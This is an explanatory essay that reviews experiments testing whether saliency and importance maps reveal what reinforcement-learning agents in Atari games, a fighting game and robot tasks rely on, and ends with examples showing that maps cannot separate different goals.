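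The researchers made their changes with ToyBox, a set of Atari games rewritten so that experimenters can edit the game state. The edited frames can still be unfamiliar to the agent, even though they contain no grey squares or blurred patches. For example, the score can count down from 3,000, which never happens in normal play.

### Moving the tunnel

The first experiment used a Breakout agent trained with the A2C algorithm, whose saliency map strongly highlighted a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient. Instead, its saliency fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. Neither this nor mirroring the layout preserved the saliency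 pattern. Saliency seemed to depend on the tunnel's position, not just on its being a tunnel.

This is good evidence that the agent has no general concept of tunnels, but it may still have learned to aim at a gap in one particular place. Although Breakout's rules are the same on both sides of the screen, an agent that has always dug its tunnels on one side has little experience of the other.

The experiment also measured saliency rather than whether the agent aims at tunnels. To test that, one would have to move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes into it.

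### Changing the displayed score

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Surprisingly, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, possibly because the agent had memorised a route and was using the score to keep its place.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixed it at one value for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. For each change, they averaged 50 runs over the first 1,000 steps of the game. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern.

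The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency. The paper gives no figure for gradients when the score was reset.

| Change to the score | Object masking | Blur method | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 0.274 | -0.10 | |
| Random | 0.142 | -0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | -0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | -0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text describes all but one of the object-masking correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are still weak, and the largest, 0.274, accounts for only 7.5% of the variation. Part of that correlation may come from the early deaths, because the researchers set saliency to zero for the rest of the run once the agent had died.

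Atrey and colleagues rightly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since much the same map can accompany good play and bad play. But their experiment supports the saliency map more than it may seem to. The map indicated that the output depended on the score, and when the researchers changed the score, the agent played differently.

We would also expect steady saliency from an agent that had memorised its route. Suppose it turns left when the score is 10 and goes up when the score is 20. If someone freezes the score at 10, the agent turns left every time and soon gets into trouble. Hiding the score would still change its action in every state, so the score would remain just as salient. The saliency map correctly shows that the agent uses the score, but not how it uses it.

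### Moving the enemies

Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again. A negative correlation means nearer enemies were more salient.

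| Enemy | Object masking, normal play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur method, normal play | Blur method, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.036 | -0.001 | -0.204 | -0.126 |
| 2 | -0.298 | 0.039 | -0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | -0.022 | -0.283 | -0.008 |
| 4 | -0.275 | -0.028 | -0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | -0.063 | -0.217 | 0.032 |

(The -0.298 is probably a misprint for -0.030, which would match its p-value of 0.35.)

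When the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on how salient they were under object masking. The researchers also report no correlation for the blur method, but their figures show a weak one for all five enemies during normal play, which mostly disappeared when the enemies were moved. So the impression that nearby enemies were more salient had some basis, but distance was probably not the cause. Enemies may come close at particular places on the board where the agent's output is sensitive for other reasons.

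The agent may still avoid enemies. The researchers didn't measure collisions in this test, and an agent that has memorised a safe route through a predictable game could avoid every enemy without responding to any of them.

### Scores as a source of hypotheses

Importance scores can still be useful. A defender can accept all these results and argue that scores are meant to suggest where to look, not to settle why an agent acts, and that experiments are needed to check the suggestions. An engineer can't test every feature in a game with 520 of them, let alone every combination, but can easily test the five with the highest scores. Atrey and colleagues take much the same view, recommending saliency maps as an exploratory tool to be followed by experiments.

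Xiong and colleagues at NetEase, the games company whose researchers built XRL-Bench, give the example of a computer-controlled fighter in the game Naraka: Bladepoint. Expert players follow a basic attack, LeftAttack, directly with a skill called ShengLong. The bot tended to make the basic attack twice before using the skill.

The engineers first checked which features generally led the bot to use ShengLong. The top five included whether the skill was available and whether the opponent was on the ground, which made sense to them. They then examined one episode in which the bot attacked at steps 10 and 11 and used ShengLong only at step 12. The feature that counted most against using it at step 11 marked the skill as unavailable. Because of a bug, the game's interface didn't register that the bot was still on the ground after an attack, so it wrongly disabled the skill. After the engineers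 fixed the bug, the bots learned to use the skill immediately after the attack.

The explanation led the engineers to an error in the code, and fixing it corrected the behaviour. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible map. It helped that the feature had a clear meaning and that the engineers could check its value against the game. The fault was in the information the bot received, so nobody had to work out what concept or purpose lay behind its choice.

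The case is weaker evidence for masking in particular, because the scores came from TabularSHAP, which explains decision trees that imitate the agent. Game software often prevents an agent from choosing an unavailable action. If this game did so, the trees may have learned the game's rule rather than anything about the policy. The paper also doesn't compare how long engineers took to debug with and without the scores.

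### Planted faults and human judges

In the hint-pixel experiment, Greydanus and colleagues planted the fault themselves, so they knew what the maps should highlight, and the maps did highlight it. But they could call the agent's behaviour a shortcut only because they knew that the pixels encoded an expert's next move. If the same block of pixels had been a fuel gauge, the map would have looked the same, but the bright patch would have been a sign of sensible play.

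Their user study, in which the maps helped students pick out the more robust agent, has the same limitation. To choose correctly, a student only had to notice that one agent relied on an odd strip at the top of the screen. The study is some evidence that maps can help people find a conspicuous fault, which is useful, but it doesn't show that people can use the maps to infer an agent's strategy.

The other user studies of masking do not either. In those studies, people matched maps with video clips, solved chess puzzles or rated how helpful the maps were. In a better test, people would describe an agent's strategy from its maps, then predict what the agent will do after a change to the game.

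### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, a sensible-looking importance map can hide a fault. The computer opponent in the Atari version constantly follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is nearly always level with the ball. An agent can then position its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The agent's map may highlight the opponent for this reason, or because the agent is aiming its shots past the opponent, as a good player would.

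In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) tested agents that scored well at Pong and whose importance maps suggested sensible reasons for their actions. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing as usual, an agent could no longer catch the ball. The ball was still visible, so the agent must have been relying heavily on the opponent's paddle.

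The importance maps didn't reveal this problem. Delfosse and colleagues credit the discovery to a different kind of agent, designed to be easy to inspect. It lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and then chooses an action with a decision tree. A person can read the tree and delete any relation that shouldn't matter. Removing the distance between the two paddles forced the agent to use the ball instead, and this kind of guidance corrected the fault.

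Hiding the opponent also made the screen unfamiliar to the agent, which could explain part of its collapse. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had reported a similar failure with nothing hidden. Its agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball, and after about 6,000 rounds they often won with the full 21 points. The researchers then matched a trained agent against people and against an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching. The agent did no better than one choosing actions at random.

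The researchers suggest that their agents had used the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was, but they inferred this from the results and didn't test it separately. The agents may instead have learned shots that beat only one kind of opponent. That would explain why they stopped winning points, but it explains play as bad as random less convincingly, because an agent that could still follow the ball should at least have returned it.

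These findings also bear on the Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied. It won over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. After seeing the maps, they concluded instead that it was carrying out a precise series of actions that worked against this opponent. They hadn't tested either explanation. The second may well be right, since other Pong agents have done badly against a new opponent, but that evidence comes from changing the opponent, not from the maps.

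### Does saliency predict what will break an agent?

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines saliency maps with tests of behaviour. The study calculates the share of total saliency that falls on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, over a fixed set of images. Its main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes credit for the output back through the network one layer at a time and doesn't use masking. The researchers repeated their key results with other methods, including the blur method.

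They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and changed the colour of the bricks. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only their average. The scores and shares are approximate.

| Algorithm | Final score | Share of saliency on the bricks | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 | 60% | almost complete failure |
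| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | almost complete failure |
| A2C | 400 | 20% | almost none |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | almost none |

QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar game scores, but their saliency shares indicated that QR-DQN was much more fragile. As a control, the researchers recoloured the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which made no difference to any of the algorithms.

This is some of the best evidence that saliency can help predict a failure, but it compares only two pairs of algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN both learn by replaying stored experience, which the researchers think partly explains their focus on the bricks, and the same training method could have made them fragile in other ways. A feature's share of the saliency is also a poor guide to how much changing it affects the agent, since the bricks had a fifth of the saliency in A2C and PPO agents and recolouring them did almost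 nothing. The test also doesn't show what the DQN agents were responding to in the bricks. They may have been tracking gaps in the wall, or their networks may have been tuned to certain colours.

A second experiment used a custom Pong game with two balls. In one version, only the first ball earned rewards. In the other, the agent also earned a reward for hitting the second ball with its paddle. Saliency was highest for the first ball in the first version and for the second ball in the other. The researchers then put 20 agents of each kind through 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference.

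The saliency maps also showed an unintended habit. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball sometimes went for it anyway, and their maps showed some saliency on it. This result links saliency to what an agent pursues more directly than most studies do. However, the rewards shaped both the saliency and the preferences, so the two could agree even if the maps didn't show the agent's reasons. The researchers also knew the rewards, which made the maps much easier to interpret.

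In the third experiment, a simulated human arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The agent relied more on its sense of the arm's position than on vision, so the researchers hypothesised that it had memorised where the buttons were. To test this, they trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random. Saliency on the buttons was significantly higher in these agents (p = 0.009), as the hypothesis predicts. But the new agents performed poorly, scoring -4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for the originals, so they are a doubtful model of how an agent should use vision. Moving the buttons for the original agents and checking whether they pressed the old positions would have been a more direct test.

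### Robots that rely on the background

*Embodied Interpretability* asks whether a robot policy fails more often when it relies on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the task. The researchers divided each image into the robot's arm, the objects and surfaces needed for the task, and everything else, such as wall colours, reflections and unrelated objects. They scored regions by blurring them, took the highest-scoring regions, and calculated

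nuisance mass ratio = (top-scoring regions that are irrelevant) / (all top-scoring regions)

If 6 of the 20 top-scoring regions show the background, the ratio is 0.3. A perfect policy should have a ratio close to zero.

They compared this ratio with the success rate on 41 simulated tasks, 23 of which the policy had not seen in training. Each task had five sets of 25 trials. The correlation was -0.77, so the ratio accounted for about 59% of the variation in success, a strong relationship for a measure that doesn't use the outcome of the task.

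The correlation between reliance on the background and failure may look stronger than it is. The researchers tried five cut-offs for what counts as top-scoring and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. The comparison also mixes familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A policy is likely to do worse on an unfamiliar task and may also respond to more of the background there, so unfamiliarity could cause both the failures and the reliance on the background. Failure could also cause that reliance, if a robot that has missed its target ends up in odd positions where the background matters more. To show that reliance on the background causes failures, researchers would have to reduce that reliance and see whether the robot succeeds more often.

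A related test altered the background's texture, its shapes or a patch of it. The more the robot's action changed, the more its importance map tended to change, with correlations of 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 respectively. The network's own attention weights gave lower correlations of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56. This is evidence for the claim that the scores follow what the policy depends on, but the test didn't measure success at the task.

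The ratio also relies on a person to decide what is irrelevant. The study counts shadows as irrelevant, but a shadow can help show how far a gripper is above a table. The evidence comes from a single policy, which the researchers fine-tuned on demonstrations instead of training by reinforcement learning.

### One pattern of dependence, two goals

We can know which features an agent uses and what they represent without knowing its purpose. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a charger at one end and a heater at the other. A lamp is green if the charger is on the right and red if it is on the left, and the two colours are equally common. The robot chooses an end, receives its reward, and the episode ends.

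One robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for reaching the heater, so it learns to seek the charger. Another gets 0 for the charger and -1 for the heater, so it learns to avoid the heater. Both turn their Q-values into probabilities with softmax. The table shows what happens when the lamp is green and an explainer masks its colour by averaging over the two colours.

| | Seeks the charger | Avoids the heater |
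|---|---|---|
| Q-value of going right | 1 | 0 |
| Q-value of going left | 0 | -1 |
| Probability of going right | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Probability with the lamp masked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Importance of the lamp for the action | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Importance of the lamp for the Q-value of going right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lamp has the same importance for both robots, whichever output the explainer measures, and the same effect on the expected return (0.231). A correct explanation of one robot is therefore also correct for the other, although they learned to do different things.

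To tell the two goals apart, an experimenter needs a choice that didn't come up in training. If the robots could see what was at each end, the experimenter could offer them the heater or an empty room. A robot that avoids heaters should choose the room, and one that seeks chargers should have no preference. If the lamp is their only input, no such test exists, because the two policies are the same function and will always act alike. Their difference in purpose then lies only in how they were trained. It would affect their behavior only if they kept learning. For example, if somebody removed the heater, the robot that avoids heaters would no longer have any reason to choose the charger.

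Trained agents are usually somewhere in between, with goals that lead to the intended behavior in training but not always later. Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment. Suppose an agent is meant to reach a coin in a platform game, and the coin is always at the end of the level during training. In these levels, an agent that has learned to reach the coin plays just like one that has learned to reach the end of the level. Blurring that part of the screen hides both the coin and the end of the level, so the region could get the same importance score for both agents.

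Moving the coin to the middle of the level would test whether the agent is heading for the coin or for the end of the level. If it went to the coin, the end of the level could not be its only goal. The agent might still be going to anything yellow, and testing that would take another experiment with a coin of a different colour.
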